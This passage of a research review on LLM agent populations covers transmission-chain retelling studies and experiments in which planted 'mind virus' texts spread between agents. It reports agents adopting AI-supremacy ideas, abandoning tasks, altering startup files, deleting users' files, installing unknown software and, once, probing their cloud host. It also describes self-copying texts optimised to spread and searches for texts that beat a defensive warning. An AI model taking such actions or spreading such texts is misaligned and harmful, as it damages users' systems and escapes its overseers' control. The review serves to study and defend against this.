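How an agent communicated depended much more on its memory and history than on its persona, though replacing either with another agent's could change how active it was. When an agent was given another agent's memory and history, its choice of contacts moved only partway towards that agent's (0.32).

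The examples show that a transferred state can redirect an agent despite its persona. The averages make it less likely that this was peculiar to one account, but they cover only four accounts, from two pairs in a single world, with one run per condition. That is too little data to estimate a typical effect size. The size of the change also varied, and one account's messaging rate moved 4.7 times as far as the difference between its own control run and the donor's. Replies from other agents may have added to such changes, since an agent that sends more messages gives others more to answer.

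The live swaps moved memory and conversation history together, so it is unclear which of the two mattered. The history contains the agent's recent output, and a model might continue that pattern even with an empty memory file. Swapping each separately would distinguish their effects. The experiments measured messaging on platforms with no repost function, so the effect on resharing remains untested.

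Alisch and colleagues cite other work in which persona was the strongest influence on deployed agents. The two results could both be right if persona matters less as an agent builds up a history. A new agent has little besides its persona to go on, while one that has run for weeks also has a long record of its past actions. If an owner rewrites the older agent's persona file but leaves its memory and history in place, its behaviour may change less than expected.

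## How does content change as agents retell it?

A repost keeps an item's original wording. An agent that retells the item in its own words can shorten it, soften it or get it wrong, and the next agent starts from that version. Agents can reword items when they post about them on Moltbook, summarise a thread for an owner or save a note in a memory file.

Researchers study these changes with transmission chains, a laboratory version of the telephone game in which each participant retells the previous one's version. They keep every version, so they can see at which step a detail disappeared. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) traces the design to psychologist Frederic Bartlett's 1932 work. Later researchers used it to find content biases, which are people's tendencies to remember and pass on some kinds of content better than others. With a language model,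 each link in the chain is usually a fresh call to the same model with the same instruction, so only the text carries over.

### Which details of a story survive

*Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023) appears to be the first study to test a model for the biases already found in people using such chains. Acerbi and Stubbersfield asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT to summarise and shorten each story from five earlier human experiments. They then gave the summary back to the model with the same request, typically for three steps, and ran five chains per experiment. The table shows how much more of one kind of content the model kept than of another.

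| Content kept more often | Compared with | Advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Details that fit a gender stereotype | Details that contradict it | 5.8 |
| Negative events | Positive events | 11.7 |
| Social information | Non-social information | 32.1 |
| Threats in a report on a product | Other statements about the product | 52.3 |
| Negative, social or biologically strange details in invented creation myths | Other details | 7.6 |

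People had shown the same preferences in the original experiments. The model also mostly resolved ambiguous details negatively, as people do. In one story, for example, a man takes an old woman's bag, and he could be helping or robbing her.

ChatGPT differed slightly from people. It kept gossip better than other social information, while people had kept both equally well. People had also kept more of the details that contradicted a stereotype early in the chain and favoured the stereotype only later, whereas ChatGPT favoured it from the first step.

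Four of the five experiments used a single text, so repeating a chain five times shows how much the model's output varies for that text but not how much results would vary across stories. The largest effect is the hardest to interpret because the product statements were meant to help a friend decide whether to buy the product. Keeping a warning that a running shoe could cause sprained ankles, while dropping a remark about smelly fabric, may just be good summarizing.

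No one appears to have repeated the five experiments on a newer model. Related work suggests that some of the results depend on what the agents are asked to do. *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (2024) had a chain of 15 agents paraphrase stories rather than shorten them. The agents tended to lengthen the stories, whereas people usually shorten them. People also invented more than ChatGPT did in *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues, 2024).

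### Drift towards an attractor

Acerbi and Stubbersfield found that most of the change happened at the first step. Perez and colleagues ran much longer chains to find out whether this is always so, in which case researchers could test a single retelling instead of a whole chain. They gave six models 20 texts written by people, including scientific abstracts, and had each model process its own output 50 times, with five chains per text. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of Llama 3, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B.

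Each chain had one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. At every step, the researchers measured four properties:

- Toxicity is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely the text is to be rude or disrespectful.
- Positivity is a sentiment score from −1 to 1.
- Difficulty is the Gunning-Fog index, which uses sentence length and the share of difficult words to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs.
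- Length is the number of characters.

In most conditions, texts late in a chain differed measurably from those after one step. This happened more often under the two looser instructions than under "rephrase". The ranking of models can also change along the chain. Under the instruction to take inspiration, Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than the smaller Llama model at the first step, but after nine steps Llama's text was much less toxic than Mistral's.

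Perez and colleagues describe this drift in terms of attractors, values towards which a property moves whatever its starting point. A hypothetical example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that each retelling turns a toxicity score x into

next score = 0.6 × x + 0.1

A text that starts at 0.9 goes to 0.64, then 0.48, then 0.39. A text that starts at 0 goes to 0.10, 0.16 and 0.20. Both are heading for 0.25, the one score that a retelling leaves unchanged, because 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.25. In general, if the rule has slope s and constant I, the attractor's position is

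position = I / (1 − s)

Each retelling multiplies the distance to the attractor by the slope, s. With a slope of 0.6, each retelling removes 40% of the remaining distance, so the strength, defined as 1 − s, is 0.4. A slope of 1 would mean no pull, and a slope of 0 would bring every text to the attractor in a single retelling.

To fit this rule, the researchers took each combination of model, instruction and property and plotted the value after 50 steps against the value in the original text. They then fitted a straight line, and its slope and constant gave the position and strength. The strength therefore describes the whole chain rather than a single retelling, and a weak pull at each step can add up to a strong one. If the slope for one retelling were 0.95, the slope over 50 would be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08, and the strength would be 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. As a check, the researchers also estimated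 the positions from only the first ten steps. By visual comparison, these estimates agreed well with the texts after 50 steps.

Every combination of model, instruction and property had a slope between −1 and 1, and so had an attractor by this definition. A slope near 0 shows that a chain's final score no longer depends on its initial score, but the final scores could still be far apart, so their spread has to be checked separately. In the Llama chains, for example, positivity scores gathered around two values, and a straight line can give only one position for both. For toxicity the spread was narrow, with scores quickly falling to near zero.

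### Why some pulls are stronger

Attraction was strongest when the models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it and weakest when they rephrased it. An instruction to keep the meaning keeps each version close to the one before. A looser instruction leaves more of the content to the model, which fills it in similarly each time. Perez and colleagues tested this explanation by changing only how much freedom the instruction allowed, and attraction again increased with freedom. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, also strengthened attraction for "rephrase" and "take inspiration" but not for "continue", which already left the model free.

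Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties. To see whether later training was responsible, Perez and colleagues compared two models with their base versions. The later training appeared to strengthen the pull on toxicity and weaken the pull on difficulty. The researchers suggest this is because people who rate a model's answers agree in disliking toxic text but disagree about how difficult a text should be. But the attractor for toxicity was in nearly the same place in the base models, so they were already drifting towards harmless text, perhaps because developers had filtered the training data.

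The attractor for length, meaning the length that texts drift toward as they are retold, depended on the model. Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini, so a population of agents that mixes models may have no single attractor. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that adding models or languages to a chain of translations often increased the distortion.

### A news story after 100 retellings

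Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and ran 100 chains of 100 steps for each text. One text was an invented 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. It contained 26 trackable details, such as names, dates, percentages and quotations.

On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived. Nearly all the losses came in the first 20 steps, after which the text was stable at about 50 words. The name of the city survived in every chain, the city council in half of them, and the vote count in 30%. Quotations, percentages and hedges such as "likely to increase" mostly disappeared within three steps. Asking the model at the end to write the information up for a human reader restored almost nothing, since it had only the last version to work from.

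Each agent was told to share "the important parts" with the next, so leaving things out was part of the task. The result therefore shows which details this model treats as unimportant, not how often it makes accidental errors. In the replication of a telephone game in *The PIMMUR Principles*, the agents' fidelity also depended on whether the prompt demanded accuracy. Scores for similarity in meaning, a common measure, can stay high even when many details are lost. The final versions of the news story still scored about 0.78 out of 1 against the original, although two thirds of the details were gone.

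Retelling also weakened disagreement. A second text described three perspectives on how organisations should use personal data and said that each involved trade-offs. After 100 steps, the texts retained an average of 0.91 of a possible three perspectives, and 59% still acknowledged a trade-off. The researchers counted a perspective as present if at least two of its keywords appeared, so shortening alone would lower the count. But the agents also tended to replace "some argue this, others that" with a framework of numbered considerations, while the texts became only slightly more one-sided.

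When agents retold a text containing four competing political arguments, the arguments that would count as strong in research on people kept 25% of their key concepts, and the weak ones kept 14%. Arguments for and against a proposal survived about equally. When agents retold each argument on its own, most of the strong arguments' advantage disappeared, which suggests that the agents were choosing between arguments and not just forgetting the weak ones faster. The evidence covers two issues and eight arguments.

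Emotion faded in every case. Five versions of a post about changing jobs ranged from flat to ecstatic, and a language model rated their intensity from 1 to 7.

| Original post | Intensity at the start | Intensity after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 2.30 | 1.06 |
| Low | 3.16 | 1.83 |
| Medium | 4.02 | 3.17 |
| High | 5.05 | 1.50 |
| Very high | 6.75 | 3.65 |

The high-intensity post ended up less emotional than the medium one, but there was only one post per level, so this reversal could come from the wording of a single post. The general decline in emotion is better supported. *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game* found a different pattern in people, who retold the surprise in a story accurately even when they changed the facts, though its chains had only three steps. The decline is consistent with ChatGPT's preference for negative events, because a summary can report a bad event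 without the language that conveyed how it felt.

Ghafouri and Ferrara then gave people either the originals or the versions from the end of the chains. Readers found the retold versions more credible and more polished, but less balanced and less emotionally resonant, and they recalled fewer facts from them. The poorer recall is unsurprising, since the retold versions had lost most of the facts. The higher credibility matters more for how content spreads. A reader who sees only the last version can't tell that a dissenting councilman has been dropped from it.

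### Does certainty rise or settle in the middle?

Retelling can make claims more certain, as when the library story lost its hedges, but it can also make them less certain. In another of their experiments, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain, which scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. After 100 steps, all ten scored close to 4.4. The most assertive texts changed more than the most tentative ones. The researchers read this as a sign that the model penalises overclaiming, but the most assertive texts had also started further from 4.4.

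Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, found that most of the five models they tested raised the certainty of a sentence 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The models paraphrased or rewrote single sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports, and another model judged whether each new version sounded more or less certain than its source. When the models paraphrased their own output five times, the scientific sentences changed mainly at the first step, but the medical ones kept gaining certainty. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the medical sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

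The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Radiology reports contain about three times as many expressions of uncertainty as the scientific sentences. If a model moves every text towards a moderate level of certainty, a collection of cautious texts will mostly become more certain. Belem and colleagues also counted how many sentences changed, not how far, so a sentence that moved from very tentative to fairly tentative counts as an increase in certainty. But a shift towards moderate certainty doesn't explain everything, because Claude and Gemini also raised the certainty of about 20% of the scientific sentences that were already confident.

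Belem and colleagues asked the models about each scientific claim and found no meaningful link between their answers and the changes in certainty, so a model's apparent belief in a claim doesn't seem to explain why it strengthens that claim. Instructions to preserve meaning, add nothing and keep the original certainty helped only partly. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, but around 40% of the rewritten sentences still differed in certainty from their sources.

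### False claims that outlast their endorsement

In most chains, an agent sees only the previous version. Agents that write about a continuing event also see new reports, some of them false, and earlier articles by other agents. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, simulated this with four models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, and twelve facts, each paired with a false version. For example, one fact was that a NASA briefing was held in Washington, and the false version placed it in Houston.

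Two agents each wrote one article per round for five rounds. Their prompts had twelve slots for source material. Six slots always held the false account, and two always held the correct one. From the third round, two more slots held either the articles from the previous round or additional outside reports of the same length. Comparing these two conditions shows the effect of giving the agents their own articles as sources.

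| Articles in the final round, out of 96 | Outside reports only | Agents' articles returned |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the complete false claim | 85 | 92 |
| Contain it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 |
| Endorse it | 22 | 14 |
| Explicitly reject it | 15 | 18 |

Returning the articles made the false claim slightly more common but less often endorsed. The writers turned assertions into reports of what others were saying, as in "Most community posts place the event in Houston". Such a sentence doesn't commit its writer to the claim, but it still gives the next writer enough information to repeat it. A fact-checker who looked only for endorsement would wrongly conclude that the error was becoming less common.

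The increase depends heavily on one model, Kimi-K2.6, which accounted for six of the seven additional articles with the false claim. Two of the other models showed no change. The overall number of articles with the false claim matters more than the increase. Even when agents received none of their own work back, 85 of 96 articles contained the claim, because false reports outnumbered correct ones three to one and kept arriving.

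A second experiment supports this reading. Liu edited the returned articles to remove the false detail, changing "place the event in Houston" to "place it in one location", and left the outside reports alone. Across the twelve facts, the writers repeated the error about as often, in 36 of 48 articles with the edit and 35 or 36 without it. They could still find Houston in the outside reports. Removing an error from agents' articles may therefore achieve little while the original source keeps publishing it. Liu put the returned articles in fixed slots in the prompt, so the experiment leaves out the search and ranking systems that would decide which articles a real agent finds.

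### Can a chain reveal what a model expects?

The theory of iterated learning offers an explanation for why a chain ends up at an attractor. Each learner fills gaps in what it received with what it already expects, so over many steps the expectations replace the message. Griffiths and Kalish proved a precise version of this in 2007. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) explains the argument and applies it to GPT-4.

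Each learner has a prior p(h), the probability it gives to every hypothesis h before seeing any data. It receives data d from the learner before it and picks a hypothesis at random according to the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis once the data are known:

p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

Each learner then generates new data from its hypothesis for the next learner. If the hypotheses along many such chains are already distributed as in the prior, the data they generate appear exactly as often as the learners expect, and averaging the posteriors over those data gives back the prior. The process therefore leaves the prior unchanged, and under mild conditions every chain approaches it, whatever the first learner saw. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) summarises experiments in which people learned a relation between two quantities from one another. They arrived at a rising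 straight line within four generations, even when the first participant had seen something quite different.

*Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (2022) had already used chains to expose the expectations of BERT, an early language model. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each question. For one question, GPT-4 predicted how long a man would live from his current age, and the program drew the next age at random between 1 and that prediction. For another, GPT-4 saw the result of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more, and the program used that proportion to generate the next ten flips. Most of the coin chains ended near all heads or all tails, as they do with people. Interpreted as a prior, this means GPT-4 expects coins to be extremely biased.

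*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) showed that a model with no such expectation could produce the same result. Suppose the model copies the proportion it sees, so that after 7 heads in 10 flips it predicts 70 in 100. The next ten flips are drawn at that rate and might give 6 heads or 9, and the model copies the new proportion. Eventually a sample comes up all heads or all tails, and every later sample is the same. The average number of heads across chains stays at 7, so 70% of the chains must end in all heads and 30% in all tails. These extremes come from the random sampling between steps, so they are not evidence of what the model believes.

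Cui and Yu test this by changing the starting value. A chain that reveals a prior ends in the same distribution wherever it starts, while the copier's final distribution depends on the starting value. GPT-4o-mini behaved like the copier on the coin task. Two Claude models and Llama 3.1 70B gave consistent results from every start, but the Claude results centred on a fair coin instead of the extremes. All the models passed the test on life expectancy. Cui and Yu did not test GPT-4, so it is still unclear what its coin results mean. Whether a chain reveals a prior depends on the model and the question, so researchers have to check each case.

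Retold stories fit the theory less well than coin flips. A chain run on one model with one prompt meets the assumption that all learners share a prior, but the proof also requires each learner to infer a hypothesis and then generate data from it with known probabilities. In the coin experiment the program generates the data, whereas in a story chain the model writes the next text directly, following an instruction that affects every step. The endpoint therefore depends on the instruction as well as the model. Perez and colleagues call this endpoint an attractor and define it as the fixed point of a repeated process, which avoids assuming that a language model has priors as people do. In their experiments, the attractor for positivity was higher for "continue" and "take inspiration" than for "rephrase".

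### Retelling is not choosing to share

Every agent in these chains was told to pass the text on, so the experiments didn't measure whether agents would do so unprompted. If each agent instead chose whether to pass the text on, and did so 82% of the time (the average for the eager personalities in Tian and colleagues' study), only about one chain in seven would reach a tenth retelling.

The preferences that govern retelling may not govern sharing. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, compared the two in people, using the same short stories. Each story had a neutral version and one with a single negative, threatening or disgusting detail. In the first experiment, 1,080 people retold the stories in chains of three. In the second, 1,200 others said whether they would share them, anonymously or with friends.

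| Added detail | Retelling | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Favoured | Favoured |
| Threatening | Favoured | No clear effect |
| Disgusting | No clear effect | Less willing when anonymous, no clear effect with friends |

People retold more of the threatening story but were not clearly more willing to share it. Retelling draws on memory, but a reader can share a text online without remembering or even understanding it. Acerbi therefore suggests that content biases may be weaker in online sharing than in word of mouth. An agent has the text in its context for both tasks, so they don't differ in their reliance on memory as they do for people, and the human result doesn't show what agents would do. ChatGPT's strong preference for threats in summaries is so far only a reason to test whether agents also prefer to share them.

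Nobody seems to have compared agents that are asked to retell stories with agents that are free to repost, rewrite or ignore them. Both groups would need to see the same pairs of stories. If the second group's rewritten versions then circulated, the study would also show whether retelling changes a story's chances of being chosen again, for instance because it has lost its emotion or sounds more credible.

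## When do agents adopt ideas that ask to be passed on?

In the retelling experiments, every agent was prompted to pass the text on. Another agent can make the same request in a message, and an agent that accepts it may then try to persuade others. Papadopoulos and colleagues call ideas that spread this way "mind viruses" and tested whether agents adopt them from one another in ordinary conversation.

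The researchers planted each idea in the first agent's instructions, so their results show how ideas spread but not how often agents come up with them unprompted, and the two rates may be very different. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) hypothesizes that agents rarely come up with a harmful strategy themselves but readily continue one that reaches them as another agent's established plan.

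The planted texts came from an automated search. A language model, usually Kimi K2.5, rewrote candidates over several generations, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best. The success rates therefore apply to texts selected for spreading, and ordinary messages between agents would presumably have lower rates.

### Six coding agents on one project

In the first setting, six agents shared a workspace, and five of them worked through a queue of coding tasks. The sixth agent's system prompt gave it the idea and the aim of spreading it, and the agent could only send direct messages. In one arrangement, it could message all the others. In another, it could message only one agent, which could then message the rest.

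The researchers tested two ideas they considered benign, concern for whale welfare and concern for AI welfare, and two they considered harmful, the global dominance of one country and the supremacy of AI over people. They tested the idea of national dominance with China, the United States and Germany and averaged the results.

At the end of a run, each coding agent received a system message saying that its context was about to be wiped and that it had one more turn to record what was important. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the agent's memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as adoption. An agent that merely retold a story about whales and passed it on scored 1, while a 3 required a contribution of its own, such as a plan to protect whales. The adoption count therefore excludes agents that amplify an idea without taking it up. The researchers had also tried scoring the conversations,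 but agents sometimes went along with an idea in their messages without adopting it in any lasting way.

Agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash adopted the idea of AI supremacy, while those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not. The benign ideas spread more widely, although DeepSeek's agents did not record AI welfare in their memory files. The researchers attribute this mainly to limited capability. When the first agent could reach only one other, adoption was low because the idea usually got no further than that agent.

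Adoption also changed what agents did. In one Haiku team, agents wrote code to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, although they had no access to email. In a Gemini team, agents abandoned their tasks, wrote manifestos and altered a startup file so the message would reappear. Agents in the Gemini teams often discussed converting or excluding teammates that had not joined, even when neither agent in the conversation had started with the idea. More serious actions were rare, but in one of 20 trials an agent probed the cloud service that hosted its workspace.

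### Chains of agents that meet once

A team of six can't show whether an idea would survive in a large population, because the first agent keeps sending messages throughout the run. The second setting removes this support by using a chain of meetings between pairs of agents. Each agent has ten turns before the harness wipes both contexts, so the idea survives only if the recipient has written it to a file and brings it up with the next agent.

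The researchers ran a fixed number of meetings at each step and divided them evenly among the latest adopters of an idea. Following every adopter would soon become impractical, because their number could grow exponentially. The fraction of successful meetings at each step estimates the chance of transmission at that step.

In this setting, they also tested ideas that ask for a specific action:

- create a text file that advertises a cryptocurrency
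- alter a developer tool so that it secretly labels the user's files
- delete files from the user's home directory
- install software from an unknown source

A recipient counted as adopting one of these four texts if it carried out the action and stored directions to spread it. All four spread on both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The success rate dropped slightly at the second step and then stayed roughly constant, as it must for an idea to keep growing. Fewer agents exactly followed the request to install software, because some inspected it before deciding. A fifth text, which asked for the user's secrets, had some success on Gemini but none on Haiku.

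Texts spread less easily when their content was harmful, but how they presented the harm also mattered. No harmful ideology spread among Haiku agents in the chains, but a request to delete a user's files did. The text presented the deletion as beneficial. A model's resistance to harmful ideas may therefore depend on whether it recognises them as harmful.

### Differences between models

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action texts. Even when the researchers planted a text in its persona file, the agent refused to follow it, removed it and warned the agent it met. The researchers then searched for texts that would spread specifically on Sonnet and found none, even when the actions were benign. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but less so when its persona file was empty.

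More capable models were not always more resistant. GPT-5.4 had rejected AI supremacy in the coding team, but it was about as susceptible to the action texts as the smaller Haiku 4.5. A single susceptibility score for each model would hide the difference between GPT-5.4's two results.

The researchers developed the texts on Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, so the comparison favours other models, which may have resisted only because the texts did not suit them. That is less likely for Sonnet, which also resisted texts developed against it. All four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or in its fellowship programme, so an independent replication would be useful.

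### Idle agents, busy agents and a warning

An agent's situation also affected whether it adopted an action text. Agents with an empty persona file and no task were the most susceptible. Giving agents a coding task reduced spread, but mainly because carriers, the agents that had already adopted the idea, were occupied with their project files and didn't mention it. A task may therefore only delay the spread, since the text remains in the carrier's files. A distinctive personality didn't reliably protect an agent. One agent told to act as a pirate accepted the software request in pirate language.

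Agents were also less trusting when told in the prompt that they had joined a network for meeting other agents. The messages still came from a single partner, so the description alone reduced adoption.

The most effective change was adding a short warning to the persona file that some ideas try to spread themselves, and that a request to do something and pass it on is a sign of one. With this warning, the action texts completely stopped spreading. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the carrier to remove the idea from its own persona file.

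The researchers then searched for texts that could overcome the warning on Haiku. In 15 generations and more than 150 texts, none spread beyond the first recipient, and the best had about a 5% chance of getting that far. This is strong evidence that the warning works against texts like these, which have to ask openly to be passed on because carriers otherwise stop spreading them. It is weaker evidence about texts that spread without an explicit request, which the search was unlikely to produce. The tests also do not show whether warned agents would refuse a legitimate request to pass something on, such as a security notice for a whole team.

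*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) gives another reason to warn agents early. A simple prior belief could make an agent ready to accept what others told it, completely unwilling to, or anything in between. Once a belief was established in a population, removing it was harder than preventing it would have been. In the chains, a warned agent had to persuade only one carrier, which is probably easier than persuading a whole group.

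### Why it matters where an agent stores the idea

Most agents that adopted an action text copied it into SOUL.md, the persona file, while others saved it in a different file. The table shows what happened when these agents met someone new.

| Carrier | Recipient adopted the idea | Carrier failed to spread it | Recipient did not accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, with the planted text | 61% | 1% | 38% |
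| Later agent, text in the persona file | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent, text in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Most of the difference between the last two rows comes from how often carriers tried to spread the idea. Carriers with the text in their persona file made a real attempt in 77% of meetings, compared with about a third for carriers with it in another file. The gap was smaller once a carrier had made an attempt, with recipients adopting the idea about 71% of the time if the carrier had it in the persona file and 55% if it was in another file.

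The model reads text in the persona file every time the agent wakes. Text in another file has an effect only if the agent opens the file, and the agent may still treat it as information rather than as an instruction. Stored text can also affect how an agent judges new material. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reproduces a log in which an agent checked a returned file against its own memory and accepted an added instruction because it recognised the instruction from that memory.

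But the agents chose where to save the text, so the figures don't isolate the effect of its location. An agent that saved it outside its persona file may have been less convinced, or may have written a weaker version. Researchers could test the effect of location by moving an identical text from one file to the other before the next meeting. The result also may not apply to ideologies, since the AI-welfare idea spread just as well through additional files.

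These rates show how many partners an agent would have to meet for an idea to grow. For the reproduction number to exceed 1, a carrier must meet more than 1/p partners, where p is the chance of adoption at each meeting:

1 / 0.55 ≈ 1.8 for the persona file

1 / 0.17 ≈ 5.9 for another file

In whole numbers, a carrier needs at least two partners in the first case and six in the second. The calculation assumes that no partner has met the idea before, that the chance of adoption is the same at every meeting and every step, and that carriers keep the idea until they have met all their partners. It also assumes that every new adopter stores the text in the same place as the carrier.

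That last assumption is unrealistic, because 88% of adopters used the persona file and 12% used another file. If a recipient's choice of file doesn't depend on the carrier's, the average chance of adoption is

0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 ≈ 0.50

and an idea needs slightly under two partners per carrier to grow. In a real network, a single encounter would often be much shorter than the ten turns each agent had here, which would lower the chance. Hearing the idea from several agents could raise it. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation*, the probability of adoption followed an S-shaped curve, and beliefs spread further on networks where an agent's contacts also knew one another. A fixed chance per meeting can't represent that effect.

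### How exact copying prevents drift

An idea can keep spreading while losing its original content, as when praise of American technology turned into concern for the stability of x86 and Linux. This happened to some ideologies from the coding team when the researchers moved them to the chains. Three of them survived ten meetings, but agents' answers to questions about the ideology reflected little of its content, and less as the chain went on. AI supremacy and German dominance did not reach the first recipient.

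Two processes weakened the ideologies. The recipient's persona file already contained OpenClaw's default text, and agents that merged the ideology with it passed on a mixture. In one chain, a declaration of AI supremacy turned into an offer to be resourceful and write some monitoring scripts. Agents also reworded the message, which made it shorter and more acceptable to them. Even small losses add up over a chain, because if each retelling has a 90% chance of keeping a claim, the claim has only about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of lasting through ten.

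An agent that copies a text exactly passes on every claim in it, along with the request to copy it. The search was not told to use exact copying, but the texts it produced for the chains included instructions to copy at least some parts verbatim. The researchers compare these texts to a quine, a computer program that prints its own source code. Gemini often replaced its whole persona file with such a text. Haiku was less likely to do this and tended to share the ideologies as additional files.

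Agents sometimes changed the texts when copying them. The researchers ran the four action texts through 20 steps and counted how many of the six-word sequences in each surviving version came from the original. To simplify the comparison, they deleted every file except the persona file between steps. Most changed versions of the file-deletion and developer-tool texts disappeared, but changes accumulated in the cryptocurrency and software texts.

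Some of these altered versions spread better than the originals in a fresh test. Selection can produce this result without any agent trying to improve the text, because the chain continues only from versions that a recipient adopted. But the test used only 50 meetings per version, which gives a standard error of up to seven percentage points. The best of several versions is also likely to look better than it is.

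### Failure on a social network

In private meetings, the recipient gives an idea their full attention. To test a more realistic setting, the researchers built a local copy of Moltbook and had six agents fill it with posts and comments. They placed a text in the newest post, where a new agent would see it. If the agent adopted the idea, they wiped its context, moved the network forward two hours and waited for it to write a post of its own. The next agent saw that post.

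No text infected a second agent in this way, despite long searches on Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers also tried agents with empty persona files and a harmless text about belonging to the network, but got the same result. Some first agents adopted the idea, but other posts influenced what they wrote next. One agent turned a simple welcome custom into a long reflection on its own identity, which gave later readers little reason to follow the custom.

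The researchers got past this problem only by having a program rewrite the persona file once an agent installed it. The resulting posts persuaded the next agent in about 60% of attempts on Gemini and 5% on GPT-5.4, and the method did not work on Haiku. Because software did the copying, the result is weak evidence of whether agents would preserve an idea themselves.

The simulation may have underestimated spread because a carrier that woke again often recognised the same few agents on the network and may have seen little point in telling them the same thing. But it also made spread easier than on the real site by placing the text where the agent was sure to find it.

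On Moltbook itself, the researchers looked for ideas that had already spread. They started with 1.4 million posts made up to 18 March, removed a token campaign that made up half of them, and used keywords and a language model to find about 2,000 posts that seemed designed to spread themselves. These came from only about 400 authors. The researchers then searched the rest of the site for posts with the same links, phrases or meaning.

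The clearest case was a campaign that asked agents to post in a particular community and repeat the invitation. Seven accounts with nearly identical timing wrote most of the posts. Some other agents complied, but posting soon stopped when the seven accounts did, so the campaign probably spread at most one step beyond them. Activity around a mock religion called Crustafarianism was more independent and lasted a little longer after its main promoter slowed down. However, fewer than ten posts from other agents repeated its installation instructions, and people who had heard about it elsewhere may have prompted some of the activity. The keyword filter would have missed ideas that spread without a request to pass them on.

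### Does talk of consciousness make an idea spread?

Many of the evolved texts had a similar style, whatever idea they promoted. They referred to consciousness and survival across memory wipes, described agents as nodes in a network, and used words such as "resonance" and "echo". Papadopoulos and colleagues call this style a viral persona. The style could have helped the texts spread, or it could be how Kimi K2.5 writes when asked for such a text.

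To tell these explanations apart, the researchers had Kimi write ten new texts for each idea, without selecting the ones that spread. If the style had become common because it helped texts spread, it should have appeared more often in the selected texts than in the new ones.

| Theme | Unselected texts | Texts selected for spread |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness or persistence | 96% | 99% |
| Formal protocols | 85% | 93% |
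| Agents as science-fiction nodes | 86% | 79% |
| Invented technical language | 36% | 45% |
| A coming unity or convergence | 50% | 14% |
| Resonance, waves or mirrors | 29% | 22% |

Selection made some themes slightly more common and others less so. Nearly every text already talked about consciousness and persistence before selection, so the generating model introduced this theme. The prompt contributed too, since the theme fell to 53% of texts when the researchers removed mentions of memory wipes and similar hints. Four of the five other models tested also used much of Kimi's style, but Llama 3.3 mentioned consciousness or persistence in only 1% of its texts.

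A theme can still help an idea spread even if selection did not put it there. The researchers tested this by having a language model rewrite the texts without the themes. In the coding team, the rewritten texts spread less well, especially the harmful ones. Rewritten texts that kept some of the themes declined less, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the whole decline. In the chains, removing the themes usually weakened the harmful ideologies but strengthened the one about American dominance. The action texts mostly spread about as well without the themes. These results suggest that the themes may help some ideas spread but aren't necessary.

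The researchers also looked for an effect inside two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-32B. They compared each model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, under instructions with the themes and under plain versions of the same instructions. They then added the average difference to the activations of agents with harmless interests such as gardening or astronomy. When asked what they wanted to do, these agents contacted another agent considerably more often as the researchers increased the amount added. At high amounts, Gemma's output became incoherent and the rate of contact fell.

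This makes it plausible that models associate the style with reaching out to others. But the original instructions may also have put more pressure on agents to spread the idea than the plain versions did. The direction would then partly represent that pressure, and the themes themselves might have no effect. Researchers could check this by matching the two sets of instructions on how strongly they urge sharing.

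### Preferences that spread without being mentioned

All these ideas spread openly, so an agent could recognise and reject them. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can also pass on a preference that its messages never mention. Their method builds on subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output.

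The researchers first told a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to favour each number from 000 to 999 in turn, and recorded how this changed its favourite animal. Favouring 613, for example, made it more likely to choose a lion. They then arranged six agents in a chain. They told the first to love one of these numbers and to spread that love, while the others had ordinary instructions. After the conversation, they asked every agent for its favourite animal. They discarded the conversations, less than 1%, in which an agent had mentioned the animal.

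For lions, talking about the ten selected numbers raised the average response rate to 427 times the baseline in the first agent and 3.1 times in the sixth. But talking about random numbers also raised it, so comparing the two is more informative. The table shows the rate at which agents named the animal after conversations about the selected numbers, divided by the rate after conversations about ten random ones.

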